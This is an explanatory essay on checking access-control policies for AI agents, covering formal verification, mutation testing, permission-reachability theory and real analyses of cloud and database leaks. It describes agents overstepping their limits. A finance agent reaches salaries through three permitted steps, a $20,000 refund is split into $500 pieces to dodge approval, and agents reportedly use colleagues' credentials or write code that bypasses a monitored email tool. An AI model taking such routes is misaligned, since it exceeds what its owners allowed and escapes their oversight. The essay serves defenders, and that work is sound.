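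AWS reports that these checks make the translations significantly more accurate, but gives no figure. The checks are convenient because nobody has to state what the company wants, but for the same reason they can miss errors. If the administrator asks for a limit of $500 and the language model writes $5,000, the checks may not catch the mistake, because the rule is neither impossible nor always true and may not conflict with any other rule. Checking the policy against the property "finance never refunds more than $500" would expose the error, but someone has to write that property first. AWS also suggests testing a policy against logs before enforcing it, which might reveal the error if the logs include a large refund.

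A proof also assumes that the facts in a request are true. Some are reliable. In AWS's discount example, the customer's tier comes from the login token, which the language model cannot alter, but the quantity comes from the tool call, which the model writes. Another AWS sample rule forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order, and it also reads the order date from the tool call. If the agent supplies the wrong date, the gateway will apply the rule correctly to that date, and the refund will go through unless the payment tool looks up the date itself. Similarly, the condition amount ≤ paid in the repaired refund rule protects the company only if the price paid comes from the company's own order records.

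A missing fact can do similar damage. According to *How We Built Cedar*, Cedar ignores any rule that produces an error during evaluation. A forbid rule that failed because the order had no date would therefore not stop the refund. The check that a rule refers only to existing parameters prevents many such errors.

### Tests and deliberate faults

A policy test is a request paired with the decision that the policy's owner expects. Three tests for the refund rule might check that a finance clerk may refund $300 but not $900, and that a warehouse clerk may not refund $300. Tests cover far fewer requests than a solver does, but they are easy to write. Engineers can also run them against the live payment system as well as the written rules, so tests can catch faults in the enforcement software that a solver reading only the policy would miss.

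One measure of whether there are enough tests is rule coverage, the share of rules that help to decide at least one test. A single test with a $300 refund covers the whole refund rule, but the same test would also pass if the rule had no limit.

Mutation testing is more demanding. A program makes copies of the policy, called mutants, and puts one small fault into each. It then runs the tests on every mutant. If any test gives a different decision from the one it gives on the original, it kills the mutant, which means that the tests would have noticed that fault. In the following mutant, "at most $500" has become "less than $500":

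| Request | Original rule | Mutant |
|---|---|---|
| Finance clerk refunds $300 | allow | allow |
| Finance clerk refunds $900 | deny | deny |
| Warehouse clerk refunds $300 | deny | deny |
| Finance clerk refunds $500 | allow | deny |

The mutant survives the first three tests, even though they cover the rule completely, but the fourth kills it. The fault in the mutant is an easy mistake to make. AWS's sample refund rules use "less than 500", which refuses a refund of exactly $500, but the explanation beside one of them mentions only that refunds over $500 will fail. The owner can use a surviving mutant to find the missing test, and sometimes discovers that nobody has decided what the policy should do in that case.

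In *A Fault Model and Mutation Testing of Access Control Policies* (2007), Martin and Xie measured how well rule coverage predicts the ability to find faults. They used 11 policies with 2 to 15 rules each, written in XACML, an older standard policy language. They created 906 faulty versions of these policies, called mutants, using 11 kinds of fault, such as removing a rule's condition, turning a permit into a deny, or changing the procedure that settles conflicts between rules. They then compared three sets of tests: 50 random requests for each policy, a small subset of those requests with the same coverage, and a set that a program built to exercise each rule.

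| Set of tests | Average tests per policy | Average rule coverage | Average share of mutants killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 50 | 88.8% | 47.1% |
| Selected from random | 3.6 | 88.8% | 38.3% |
| Built to exercise each rule | 5.6 | 98.6% | 59.0% |

Even the best set, which covered nearly every rule, missed about two mutants in five, so high coverage is only weak evidence that the tests are good. Low coverage is much more reliable as a warning, since a test cannot reveal a fault in a rule it never reaches. On the conference policy, the random requests reached no rules and killed no mutants, while the 15 purpose-built tests killed 96 per cent.

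The kill rates probably understate how many real faults the tests would catch, because some mutants behave exactly like the original policy and no test can kill them. Martin and Xie used Margrave to look for these and flagged fewer than 1 per cent, but Margrave could not analyse changes to conditions or some of the changes to how rules combine. The tests killed fewer than 11 per cent of the mutants with a changed conflict procedure. Many of these mutants may have behaved like the original, because the procedure matters only when rules overlap. Martin and Xie also never altered a comparison inside a condition, so their experiment would not have produced the $500 mutant above.

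NIST's *Verification and Test Methods for Access Control Policies/Models* (Hu, Kuhn and Yaga, 2017) recommends using proofs and tests together to check rigorously that a policy captures what its writers wanted, because misconfigured policies compromise systems more often than encryption failures do. It covers mutation testing and model checking, in which a program explores the states that a model of the system can reach.

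It also covers combinatorial testing, which chooses tests so that every pair, or every triple, of values occurs together at least once. Five attributes with four possible values each have 1,024 combinations, but 16 well-chosen tests can include every pair. A small set of tests can therefore find faults that appear only when, for example, a particular role is combined with a particular kind of order. NIST's *Access Control Policy Tool*, a prototype begun in 2009, combines the approaches. A user composes a policy, checks its properties with a model checker and generates tests from the same model.

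### When the author is wrong

Mutation testing treats the original policy as correct. If the policy allows a $400 refund on a $30 order, a hurried tester may record "allow" as the expected answer, and the test will then fail when someone closes the gap. Proofs have a similar weakness. Fisler and colleagues concede that people rarely state all the properties they need, which is why they built the comparison of versions. An owner who forgot the price when writing the refund rule will probably forget it again when writing the properties.

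AWS writes that organisations need "mathematical certainty that their policies will behave as intended". The solver provides certainty about which requests the rules permit. It can help check whether the company intended to permit those requests only as far as somebody has expressed that intention.

Research on agents has mostly ignored this problem. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, reviewed 39 papers published since 2023 and found that every enforcement mechanism assumed a correct policy from a trustworthy author. None of the papers examined what happens if the policy contradicts itself, is too broad by mistake, or grants extra access because its author lacked the time to write narrower rules.

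Rashidi suspects that such errors cause at least as much real-world risk as weak enforcement does. His main evidence is a study of 1,709 lists of forbidden commands that developers had published on GitHub. A language model proposed ways around each list, and the researchers tested them in an isolated environment. Depending on the type of bypass, between 69.0 and 98.6 per cent of the lists failed. But such lists are especially fragile, because an agent needs only one harmful command that the author left out. Cedar refuses any request that no rule permits, so these percentages are a poor guide to how often Cedar policies contain mistakes.

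The review has one author, its search was not exhaustive, and 8 of its 17 categories contain only one paper each. It also leaves out the older work on policy analysis, which dealt with policy authors' mistakes from the start. Margrave and the NIST guidance both exist because people write policies that don't do what they meant. The older tools can show a mistake through a counterexample, a list of changed requests or a surviving mutant, but the policy author still has to recognise it.

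Even an author who makes no mistakes gets answers about only one request at a time. Cedar always returns the same decision for the same request and data, which AWS considers a strength. Cedar can do this because the language has no operations that store or change anything, but this also means a Cedar rule cannot keep count. The finance agent's daily limit of $10,000 works only if the payment application adds up the day's refunds and supplies the total with each new request. If that total is accurate, the solver can prove that no single refund takes the day past $10,000. The owner needs methods that examine sequences of requests to find harm that builds up over many permitted requests, or a forbidden result that takes several permitted steps.

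Suppose the finance agent issues twenty refunds of $500 on Monday and another twenty on Tuesday. Every request satisfies the formula *Allow*, and neither day's total exceeds $10,000. The property "finance never refunds more than $500" is true of all forty refunds. Together they cost the company $20,000, but none of the formulas the solver checked includes that total.

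## Permitted steps that combine into a forbidden result

Forty permitted refunds do harm because their amounts add up. Permitted steps can also do harm when each one sets up the next and the last gives the agent something the policy denies it. For example, the company forbids its finance agent to read salaries. A solver would confirm that the policy refuses every request the agent could make for the salary table, but the agent can still find out what everyone earns.

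### Three steps to the salaries

The agent is allowed to edit some scheduled jobs, including one that exports the day's invoices each night. This job runs under the payroll account, perhaps because whoever set it up needed access to the finance database and had that account at hand. The payroll account can read salaries because it is used to pay them. The agent checks the invoices every morning, so it is allowed to read the job's output.

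Suppose the agent adds a line to the job that copies the salary table into the export. The scheduler runs the job that night, and the agent opens the file the next day. The system makes three decisions:

| Step | Principal | Request | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Finance agent | edit the export job | allow |
| 2 | Payroll account | read the salary table | allow |
| 3 | Finance agent | read the export | allow |

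Each decision is correct under the policy. The rule against reading salaries never applies, because it names the finance agent and the request for the salary table comes from the payroll account. The owner wanted "the finance agent never learns a salary" to be an invariant, a statement that must stay true whatever sequence of actions occurs, but the rule blocks only one way of breaking it.

A clerk with the same permissions would probably never find this route. The clerk knows about the export, a systems administrator knows which account runs it, and the payroll staff know what that account can read, but nobody has a reason to combine these facts. A curious clerk would also have to write a database query and wait overnight for the result, and the log would record their name.

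An agent may have a reason to combine permitted steps. Suppose a manager asks it for staff costs by department, but the policy denies it access to the salary table. The agent can list the scheduled jobs, read their settings and notice the payroll account within seconds. The agents in Lim and Neo's audits usually found a way around a read-only file, although that detour was much shorter than this one. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) warn in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* that a constraint can itself push an agent towards a path nobody anticipated. They offer no experiment to support this, but it follows from the way an agent with a goal treats a refusal as a reason to try something else. A new forbid rule may therefore increase the use of whatever gaps remain.

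### The confused deputy

The export job is an example of the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its own authority to carry out instructions from someone who has less. The name comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which describes events from about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics about the use of the programming language and stored them in a system directory called SYSX, so the operators let it write to files there. As EPFL's summary of the case explains, SYSX also held the billing records. A customer named the billing file for the debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the bills.

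The customer had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and the system checked the compiler's permission. A lecture from UT Austin points out that the compiler had two sources of authority, the customer and the administrator. A request to open a file did not specify which one the compiler was relying on. It needed the administrator's authority for its statistics but should have used only the customer's for the debugging output.

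The incident convinced Hardy that computers needed capabilities, the unforgeable tickets in Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary. With capabilities, the customer gives the compiler a ticket for the output file instead of typing the file's name. Customers have no ticket for the billing file, so they cannot direct the compiler to it.

The export job gives the finance agent even more control than the compiler gave its user, because the agent supplies instructions as well as a file name. The company could run the job with the permissions of whoever last edited it, so that the database would refuse step 2. It could also let a principal edit a job only if the principal already has every permission of the account that runs the job.

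An agent can also be the confused deputy. A warehouse clerk who may not issue refunds could ask the finance agent to issue one, and the payment system would receive a valid request from the finance agent. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026), a proposed specification for controlling agents' actions, lists confused deputy attacks as a threat. The more an agent is allowed to do, the more useful it is as a deputy. Errico's example of excess access is a calendar tool with administrator rights over a whole workspace.

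### Can any sequence of commands leak a right?

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) stated the general question mathematically in *Protection in Operating Systems*. They represented a system's permissions as a table with a row for each subject (a user or running program), a column for each object (such as a file), and a set of rights in each cell. A command checks that certain rights are present and then changes the table by entering or deleting rights, or by creating or destroying subjects or objects. For example, a command might let a file's owner give somebody else the right to read it. The safety question is whether any sequence of commands, starting from the current table, can enter a given right in a cell that did not contain it.

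One of their examples resembles the export job. In this example, a subject may read a file "indirectly" if it has a special right over a second subject that can read the file. The command for this enters the read right in the first subject's cell and immediately deletes it. The table is the same before and after, but the first subject may have read the file in between, so Harrison and colleagues count the temporary entry as a leak. Likewise, an auditor who compared the finance agent's permissions before and after the salary export would find no difference.

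They proved that no algorithm can answer the safety question correctly for every system. The proof uses Turing machines, simple theoretical computers that read and write symbols on an endless tape while moving between a finite number of internal states. No algorithm can determine, for every such machine, whether it will ever reach its final state. Harrison and colleagues showed how to build a permission table that imitates any Turing machine:

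1. Each cell of the tape becomes a subject, and each subject owns the next one, which keeps the cells in order.
2. A subject's rights over itself record the symbol in its cell. One additional right marks the cell that the machine is reading and the machine's current state.
3. Each move of the machine becomes a command that checks these rights and replaces them. When the machine reaches the end of the tape used so far, the command creates another subject.

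The right that represents the final state appears in the table only if the machine reaches that state. An algorithm that decided safety for every system could therefore decide whether any given Turing machine finishes, which no algorithm can do.

An owner may still be able to analyse a particular system despite this result. Harrison and colleagues compare the problem to ambiguity in the grammars of programming languages. No algorithm can tell whether an arbitrary grammar is ambiguous, but people have proved that many useful grammars are not. A real computer also has room for only so many files and users, which makes the question decidable in principle but still hard to answer. Even when no command can create anything, the problem is PSPACE-complete, like the analysis of wildcards in AWS policies.

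Harrison and colleagues found that the problem is easier, though still NP-complete, when each command makes only one change. A proposed path is then quick to check, but finding one may take exponentially long. They admitted that such systems are not very realistic, since even creating a file and recording its owner takes two changes. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later found that the proof for this case wrongly ignored deletions, but they repaired it and the result stands. They proved that whether a named subject can get a named right to a named object is also undecidable in general, and this is the question an owner is most likely to ask.

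Other designs are much easier to analyse. In 1976, Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a system whose safety a program can decide in time proportional to the system's size, according to O'Reilly's textbook chapter *Foundational Results*. How hard it is to decide safety therefore depends on which changes a system allows.

### Roles that administrators can change

Most companies use roles, and administrators decide who holds them. A typical rule lets one kind of administrator assign a role to anyone who holds a second role but not a third. Administrators may also revoke roles, and an exclusion rule may prevent anyone from holding two particular roles at once. The owner of the finance agent might want to know whether any series of these changes could give the agent the payroll role.

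Jha, Li and colleagues, in *Towards Formal Verification of Role-Based Access Control Policies*, worked out how hard this is to answer under different restrictions:

| What the rules allow | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Revocation, plus exclusions or conditions that a user must *not* hold a role | PSPACE-complete |
| The same, but no revocation | NP-complete |
| Revocation, but no exclusions and no "must not hold" conditions | linear time |
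| Revocation and exclusions, but no conditions on who may receive a role | polynomial time |

If nobody can revoke a role, a user gains each role at most once, so the shortest path has no more steps than there are roles. With revocation, the shortest path may be exponentially long, because a user may have to gain and lose the same roles repeatedly. The last row matters in practice because, according to Jha and colleagues, Oracle's database assigns roles this way.

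These analyses also need a list of people the owner trusts. An administrator who can assign any role can put the agent in payroll, and a report that includes this path is useless. Jha and colleagues therefore leave out the actions of trusted principals. In their example, a bank forbids anyone to be both a loan officer and a cashier. To move a cashier named Carl to the loan desk, one administrator must revoke his cashier role, a second must make him an ordinary employee again, and a third must make him a loan officer. If the bank trusts at least one of the three not to cooperate, Carl can't make the move.

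Much of this work also assumes that administrative roles are separate from ordinary ones, so the analysis needs to follow only one user at a time. Ferrara, Madhusudan and Parlato, in *Policy Analysis for Self-administrated Role-Based Access Control*, explain that without this assumption the obvious method has to track every user, and the number of possible states explodes. A company that lets agents assign roles to other agents can't make this assumption. Using attributes instead of roles doesn't avoid the problem. *Reachability Analysis for Attributes in ABAC with Group Hierarchy* (2021) describes earlier research which found that determining who can acquire which attributes is also PSPACE-complete in general.

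### Searching for a path

*Policy Analysis for Administrative Role Based Access Control*, by Sasturkar, Yang and colleagues, connected these questions to planning, the branch of artificial intelligence that looks for a series of actions leading to a goal. Planning represents the world as a set of facts. Each action has preconditions, the facts that must hold before it can happen, and effects, the facts it adds or removes. An owner can use the same representation to look for a forbidden result by setting it as the goal.

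For the salary example, the starting facts are:

- **A**: the agent may edit the job.
- **B**: the job runs under the payroll account.
- **C**: the payroll account may read salaries.
- **D**: the agent may read the job's output.

The actions are:

| Action | Needs | Adds |
|---|---|---|
| Agent reads the salary table | permission to read salaries | **G**: the agent knows the salaries |
| Agent edits the job | A | **E**: the job copies salaries |
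| Scheduler runs the job | B, C, E | **F**: the output contains salaries |
| Agent reads the output | D, F | **G**: the agent knows the salaries |

The list has to include the scheduler's run, even though the agent does not perform it, because an analyst who listed only the agent's own requests would miss the path.

Breadth-first search examines every state that is one action away from the start, then every state two actions away, and so on:

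1. Put the starting state in a queue.
2. Take the first state from the queue. If it contains the goal, stop and report the actions that led there.
3. Find every action whose preconditions hold in this state, and work out the state that each would produce.
4. Add each new state to the end of the queue, with a note of how the search reached it. Discard any state that the search has already seen.
5. Return to step 2. If the queue is empty, no path to the goal exists in the model.

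At the start, the facts are {A, B, C, D}. The agent lacks permission to read the salary table, so the first action is impossible. The output contains no salaries yet, so reading it achieves nothing. Only the edit is possible, and it produces {A, B, C, D, E}. Editing the job again leads back to the same state, so the search discards it. Running the job adds F, and reading the output then adds G. The search stops and reports three steps: edit, run, read. No shorter path exists, because the search would have found it earlier.

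The owner can then test a repair by changing a fact and searching again. Removing D, so that the agent can no longer read the output, blocks this path. But if the job can also write to a shared folder that the agent may open, and the model includes that action, the search will find a new path through the folder. Removing B is a better repair. If the job's account can read only invoices, the edit is still possible, but the salaries never reach the output, wherever the job sends it. Applying least privilege to the job's account as well as the agent's would have prevented the problem.

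### Why removals make the search expensive

Every action in the example adds a fact and removes none. Performing one action therefore never prevents another, and the order matters only when one action needs a fact that another adds. This means the program can keep a single growing set of facts instead of storing separate states. It adds the effects of every action whose preconditions hold, and repeats until a complete pass adds nothing new. The set has then reached a fixed point and contains every fact that any sequence of actions could produce.

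A laptop can do this in a moment for 1,000 actions. Each useful pass performs at least one action for the first time, so there are at most 1,000 useful passes. Each pass checks 1,000 actions, which makes about a million checks in total. Better bookkeeping makes the time proportional to the model's size, which is how Jha and colleagues obtained the linear result in their table.

Suppose the company notices the danger and creates two roles, one for editing jobs and one for reading their output, and forbids anyone to hold both at once. The agent may still switch between them. It edits the job, gives up the editing role, takes the reading role and opens the file. The agent never held both roles at once, but its edit stayed in the job after it gave up the editing role. This path requires the agent to give up a permission, so the search has to record which permissions the agent holds at each point.

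Thirty facts that can each be true or false allow more than a billion combinations, and sixty allow about a billion times as many. In difficult cases, a search may have to visit most of them.

A quick approximation assumes that no fact is ever removed and ignores every condition that requires a fact to be absent. If the salaries can't be reached under those assumptions, they can't be reached in the real system either, at least as far as the model describes it. If they can be reached, the path may be a false alarm, and the owner needs the slower search to find out.

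Jha and colleagues used a similar idea to shrink the problem before searching. Their program discarded rules that could never take effect and rules about roles irrelevant to the question. In one randomly generated case with 100 roles, this left 20 of the 250 rules. The smaller model still had about 10⁴⁹ conceivable states, but only 75,264 were reachable. A model checker finished in 0.94 seconds, whereas without the pruning it had not finished after 30 minutes. A case with only 25 roles took 73 seconds because 57 of its 79 rules remained. Jha and colleagues generated or designed these cases themselves, and they only conjecture that a typical question in a large company involves few of its roles.

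### Multi-step attacks on cloud permissions

Shevrin and Margalit (2023), in *Detecting Multi-Step IAM Attacks in AWS Environments via Model Checking*, applied this kind of search to real cloud accounts. In AWS, a role is an identity that a person or program can take on temporarily. Their opening example has an administrator role for department 2, which may create and change any role whose name starts with "dept2/" except itself. A store of classified files admits only roles from department 1. An attacker who steals the administrator's credentials needs five steps:

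1. Create a new role with a name that starts with "dept2/".
2. Give it full permissions over file storage.
3. Take on the new role.
4. Delete the policy that restricts the classified files.
5. Read the files.

The company had barred the administrator from changing its own permissions, but not from creating a stronger role and using that instead. A sufficiently powerful role could delete the rule that protected the files. None of these permissions looks like a wildcard that grants full access, so a scanner that searches for dangerous text might not flag them.

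Shevrin and Margalit wrote a logical formula that describes the permissions, AWS's rules for combining policies, and the effect of each action that could help an attacker. Their model checker uses a solver to check whether the attacker can reach the target in one step, then in two, and so on up to a chosen limit. To keep the formula manageable, they assumed that an attacker who rewrites a policy always makes it as permissive as possible, so the formula does not represent the rewritten text. An attacker in this model may also give up permissions early to gain more later, so the simple fixed point would not have been enough.

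The researchers first planted known mistakes in data from a large financial institution. In single accounts with 200 to 700 resources, the program found paths of one to five steps in under 40 seconds on a laptop. A version that processed names as text, instead of first translating them into true-or-false variables, found none of the five-step paths within 20 minutes. In a harder test, the program searched several accounts for a two-step path without being given the attacker's starting point. This took 26 seconds for 5 accounts, 63 seconds for 10 and 389 seconds for 80. The paper's abstract gives a time of less than a minute for "tens of AWS accounts", which is faster than the times measured for 10 and 80 accounts.

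A security team at a large financial institution then used the tool on about 100 accounts that were not yet in production. The team asked 141 questions, such as who could end up reading a particular store of files. The tool found at least one path for 99 of the questions. About 60 per cent of the paths had a single step, and some of these single-step paths belonged to people who were supposed to have access. Only two paths had five steps. Shevrin and Margalit estimate that about half of the findings needed a correction, and changing one policy was usually enough to block most of the paths to a target.

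In one finding, somebody had apparently copied a policy from another account. The policy prohibited a role from performing certain actions, but it still contained the original account's number, so it blocked nothing in the new one. A reviewer who checked only which actions it prohibited would have approved it.

The researchers themselves estimated that half needed correction, and they counted every path of two or more steps as a real attack. The data came from a financial institution's test accounts, which may be more or less tidy than other companies' systems. The 42 questions for which the tool found no path are limited evidence of safety, because it looked no further than ten steps and the researchers had removed the part of the algorithm that could prove no path exists. Still, the experiment found multi-step gaps in policies written by a professional team before anybody used those gaps.

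Later work on agents addresses the same problem. Errico calls it compositional risk, giving the example of an agent that is allowed both to read a confidential file and to send email. Kaptein and colleagues describe a financial institution that must keep its advisers' knowledge of pending deals from its traders. An advisory agent reads about a deal and then delegates a task to a trading agent. Each agent stays within its permissions, but the exchange can bring restricted information into the trading agent's work. Neither paper adds evidence on how often such paths exist, because Errico's is a specification and Kaptein and colleagues describe theirs as conceptual and report no experiments.

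Their examples do show a limit of searching in advance. The company can close the salary path by changing the job's account, because exporting invoices never required access to salaries. But an assistant that prepares reports may need both the database and email every day. The search will correctly report a path from confidential data to an outside address for every such assistant, but the owner can't remove either permission without stopping the work. Both papers therefore propose judging each action at run time in light of earlier ones.

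### Graphs of privilege

Many security teams use a simpler version of this search. They draw a graph with a point for each person, program, account and resource, and an arrow wherever control of one gives control of, or access to, another. An arrow might mean "can reset the password of", "can edit the code of" or "runs under". A program can then list everything the finance agent can reach, or work backwards from the salary table and list everything that can reach it. Each search takes time proportional to the size of the graph. The team can also look for an arrow that many paths share, since removing it may close all of them.

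The method builds on earlier work in network security. Shevrin and Margalit describe researchers who used model checkers, and others who used logic programs, to map every route through a network to an undesirable state. Jha and colleagues explain that logic programs did well there because analysts could assume that an attacker who gains a privilege never loses it.

An ordinary arrow starts from one point, but an action may need several facts to be true at once. In the salary example, the arrows lead from the agent to the job, then to the payroll account, then to the salaries. A search would report this path even if the agent had no way to read the job's output or otherwise get the salaries out. The team can add points that can be reached only through several arrows at once, but this turns the graph back into the list of actions and preconditions. A plain graph is a good first check, and the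 fuller search can then test the paths it reports.

### What the model leaves out

Shevrin and Margalit quote a survey's warning that formal methods "will not answer questions that are not posed". Their own model leaves out firewalls, so it may report a path that the network would block, and it misses any attack that uses an action nobody has described. They expected researchers to keep adding newly discovered tricks.

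Analysts often leave out application logic. Suppose the finance agent may read the total pay of each department. If a department has only one employee, the total is that person's salary. In a larger department, the agent could work out a new employee's salary by subtracting the total before they joined from the total afterwards. The policy and the list of accounts include neither calculation, so the search finds no path unless an analyst who knows the reports adds the missing action. Payroll staff may be better than security specialists at spotting such cases.

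The model may also lack tools that the agent has. An employee may have connected a spreadsheet service with its own login, or left a working credential in a file, as in the audits where agents used a colleague's credential. An owner who builds the model from the official policy will miss both. Shevrin and Margalit assume that the attacker already knows every resource in the organisation. This is a sensible precaution with agents that begin by listing what they can reach, but the analyst needs an equally complete list. The owner can find gaps in the model by checking the agent's logs for actions that the model doesn't include.

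Code that an agent writes is harder to list in advance, because no analyst can describe every program it might write. Kaptein and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes a function to send email directly, bypassing the email tool that the company monitors. They wrote in March 2026 that most agents in companies could not run code without constraints, but coding agents do so routinely.

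Shevrin and Margalit met a similar problem with AWS functions, which are small programs that run under a role of their own. An attacker who can replace a function's code can make it print the role's credentials. Shevrin and Margalit assumed, without modelling the code, that anybody who could rewrite and run a function could do everything its role could do. An owner can likewise treat permission to edit the export job as permission to do whatever the payroll account may do. This will produce false alarms, because some edits are harmless and the job may have no way to pass on what it reads. The owner also needs to know which account the code runs under and what that account can reach. If the agent's own workspace has an open connection to the internal network, the owner also has to list every service that accepts requests from that workspace without a login.

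## Permitted requests that add up to too much

Reaching the salary table took three different actions, but an agent can also do harm by repeating one ordinary action until the results add up to something the owner would refuse. Checking each request on its own can't prevent this, because the millionth request passes the same check as the first.

### Three and a half billion WhatsApp accounts

Enumeration means trying every possible value of an identifier, such as a phone number, to learn which ones exist. To work, WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service, must let users check which phone numbers have accounts. The app uploads the numbers in a user's address book, and the servers return the registered ones. In *Hey there! You are using WhatsApp*, a study led from the University of Vienna, Gegenhuber, Frenzel and colleagues (2025) tested how often one user could make this request.

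The researchers generated a list of plausible mobile numbers from Google's library of national number formats, which gave them 646 billion numbers for 245 countries. Austria and Indonesia accounted for 93 per cent of these, so the team kept only the ranges that seemed to be in use there, which left 63 billion. They queried WhatsApp's servers through an open-source program that imitates the official client, with 50,000 numbers in each query. They ran five sessions from one university server, and each session checked about 7,000 numbers a second. At that rate, checking the whole list takes about three weeks.

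Between December 2024 and April 2025, researchers found 3.5 billion WhatsApp accounts, along with the profile photos and texts that users had left public. They made no effort to hide. WhatsApp's only reaction was one temporary ban, which the researchers attribute to an error of their own.

Anyone who has a friend's number may reasonably check whether that friend uses WhatsApp, and one answer reveals very little. But the answers for all numbers together give spammers a list of live numbers and identify users in countries that ban the service, such as China and Myanmar.

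Meta was slow to respond. The researchers had reported weak rate limits in September 2024, before the study began. Meta marked a second report, in March 2025, as a duplicate, and closed a third in April as "not applicable". In August the researchers sent Meta the finished paper with a publication date, and eight days later Meta asked for a delay. The two sides then worked together, and the researchers confirmed that new limits were effective by early October. WhatsApp said in a statement that the study had compiled basic public information "in a novel manner that exceeded our intended limits". WhatsApp had mostly not enforced those limits, which is usual for owners whose policies have gaps.

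### One salary from two averages

Repetition can also reveal a fact that no single answer contains. Suppose the finance agent may not read salaries but may ask for the average pay of any group of five or more people. It asks about a team of ten and gets $62,000. It then asks about the same team without its manager and gets $60,000. The manager earns

10 × $62,000 − 9 × $60,000 = $80,000

Both groups are well above the minimum size. Raising the minimum doesn't help, because the average salaries of a thousand people and of 999 of them still reveal the salary of the person left out.

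Denning, Denning and Schwartz, in *The Tracker* (1979), showed how far this goes. They considered a database of *n* people that answers questions about a group only if it has at least *k* members and at most *n* − *k*. The upper limit stops a user from asking about everybody and then about everybody except one person. In their example, a college has 12 employees and *k* is 2. Someone wants the salary of Dodd, the only woman who is a professor of computer science. The system refuses a question about a group of one, but it answers these four:

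| Group | People | Total salaries |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 7 | $104,000 |
| Women | 5 | $90,000 |
| Men, plus any female computer science professor | 8 | $119,000 |
| Women, plus any female computer science professor | 5 | $90,000 |

The first two totals include every employee once and add up to $194,000. The last two include Dodd twice and add up to $209,000, so the $15,000 difference is her salary.

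The group "men" is what Denning and colleagues call a general tracker. Any group with between 2*k* and *n* − 2*k* members can serve as one, and most databases have many. The same general tracker works against every person in the database. A simpler kind of tracker has to be built separately for each victim, from facts the questioner already knows. With ten such facts, finding one takes at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 queries. A clerk would give up long before that, but an agent sending one query a second would finish within about 17 minutes.

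Raising *k* far enough to block trackers makes most useful questions unanswerable, and the paper concludes that "compromise is straightforward and cheap". *Secure Databases* (Dobkin, Jones and Lipton, 1979), in the same journal issue, explains that access rules don't help because even the sophisticated mechanisms of the time had "no notion of a history of information already given out".

### When the answers are slightly wrong

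An owner might add error to each answer so that subtraction no longer gives an exact result. In 2003 Dinur and Nissim proved that this fails if the user can ask enough questions. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) sets out the argument. Each of *n* people has a secret that is either 0 or 1, such as whether they received a bonus. The attacker knows enough about them to tell them apart and asks how many people in various groups have a 1. Each answer may be wrong by up to *e*.

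Suppose the attacker asks about every possible group, then picks any list of guessed secrets that fits all the answers to within *e*. That list is wrong about at most 4*e* people. If it were wrong about more, then more than 2*e* of the errors would be of the same kind, say a guess of 0 where the truth is 1. The attacker asked about exactly that group of people, and the true and guessed counts for it would differ by more than 2*e*. They couldn't both be within *e* of the answer, so the attacker would have rejected the list. With 1,000 employees and answers that are off by up to 50, the attacker guesses at least 800 of the secrets correctly.

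This version is impractical for all but tiny databases because there are 2ⁿ possible groups. Dinur and Nissim's second attack uses random questions, and the number it needs grows only in proportion to *n*. An ordinary optimisation program can find the guesses. The attack works when the error is well below the square root of *n*, which is about 32 for 1,000 employees. Larger errors don't guarantee privacy, because other attacks work despite them.

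Such attacks also work in practice. Some of the same researchers reconstructed data from Diffix, a commercial system designed to prevent this. The US Census Bureau ran a larger reconstruction in 2018 and then adopted differential privacy for the 2020 census, which sets a mathematical limit on how much one person's record can affect the published answers. The protection depends on the number of questions as well as the amount of noise, so an owner who expected a few dozen questions from each analyst may have added far too little noise for an agent that asks many more.

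### Forty refunds of $500

The forty refunds described earlier could all belong to one order. Suppose a manager tells the agent to refund a $20,000 order. The payment system rejects the full amount because nobody has approved it, so the agent splits it into refunds of $500 over two days. This resembles what bank investigators call structuring, in which a customer splits a deposit to keep each part below the reporting threshold.

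The rule is weak because it limits a quantity that the requester chooses. A clerk could split the refund too, but would have to fill in forty forms and would probably realise that this evades the approval. An agent may treat $500 as a technical limit on each call, like a limit on file upload size.

The earlier repair, that no refund may exceed what the customer paid, doesn't help here because each $500 refund is below the $20,000 price. It would even let the agent refund a $500 order forty times, unless the system subtracts earlier refunds from the amount paid. A better rule adds up all unapproved refunds on the same order. The owner should probably add them up by customer as well, or the agent could spread the money over several orders.

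### Documents that nobody had found

Workplace assistants have already exposed gaps of this kind. Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using company documents, and Microsoft says it shows them only data they have permission to view. Microsoft still calls oversharing one of the most common risks organisations face when they introduce Copilot, according to its deployment guidance. One cause it lists elsewhere is sharing with "everyone except external users", a group that includes all staff.

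A personnel file shared this way may have sat unnoticed in a folder for years. With Copilot, an employee may find it by asking an innocent question about pay. The permission is the same, but finding the file takes much less effort.

Microsoft warned that accidental access often forces IT departments to slow or pause a rollout, but it did so in an invitation to a session about its tools for tidying up permissions. It sells both those tools and Copilot, so it has a reason to present oversharing as a problem that customers can fix. The Australian government's trial is a more independent source. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Whole-of-government adoption of generative AI* found that poor data security and information management could lead Copilot to access sensitive information inappropriately. IDM's *APS Copilot Trial Highlights Information Governance Shortcomings* quotes a participant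 who said users had found information they shouldn't have had access to, but called this "a governance and data management issue - not a Copilot issue".

The participant was right that the permissions needed fixing, since they were wrong before Copilot arrived. But the information they exposed had been protected by nobody looking for it, and Copilot removed that protection. The trial results don't include a rate for such discoveries. The trial covered 56 agencies and nearly 6,000 licences, and according to The Decoder's *Australian government pilots Microsoft Copilot with mixed results*, some questions drew only a few hundred responses.

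### What a rate limit allows

A common way to limit repetition is the token bucket. These tokens are just counters and have nothing to do with login tokens. The bucket holds at most *b* of them and gains *r* every second until it is full. Each request uses one, and the system refuses requests while the bucket is empty. Since a user can start with at most *b* tokens and gains at most *rT* more during a period of *T* seconds, the number of requests in that period is at most

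*b* + *rT*

With *b* = 100, *r* = 1 and *T* = 3,600 seconds, one identity can make 3,700 requests in an hour. That is generous for a person. But if a company runs 500 agents and each has its own credential, together they can make 1.85 million in the same time.

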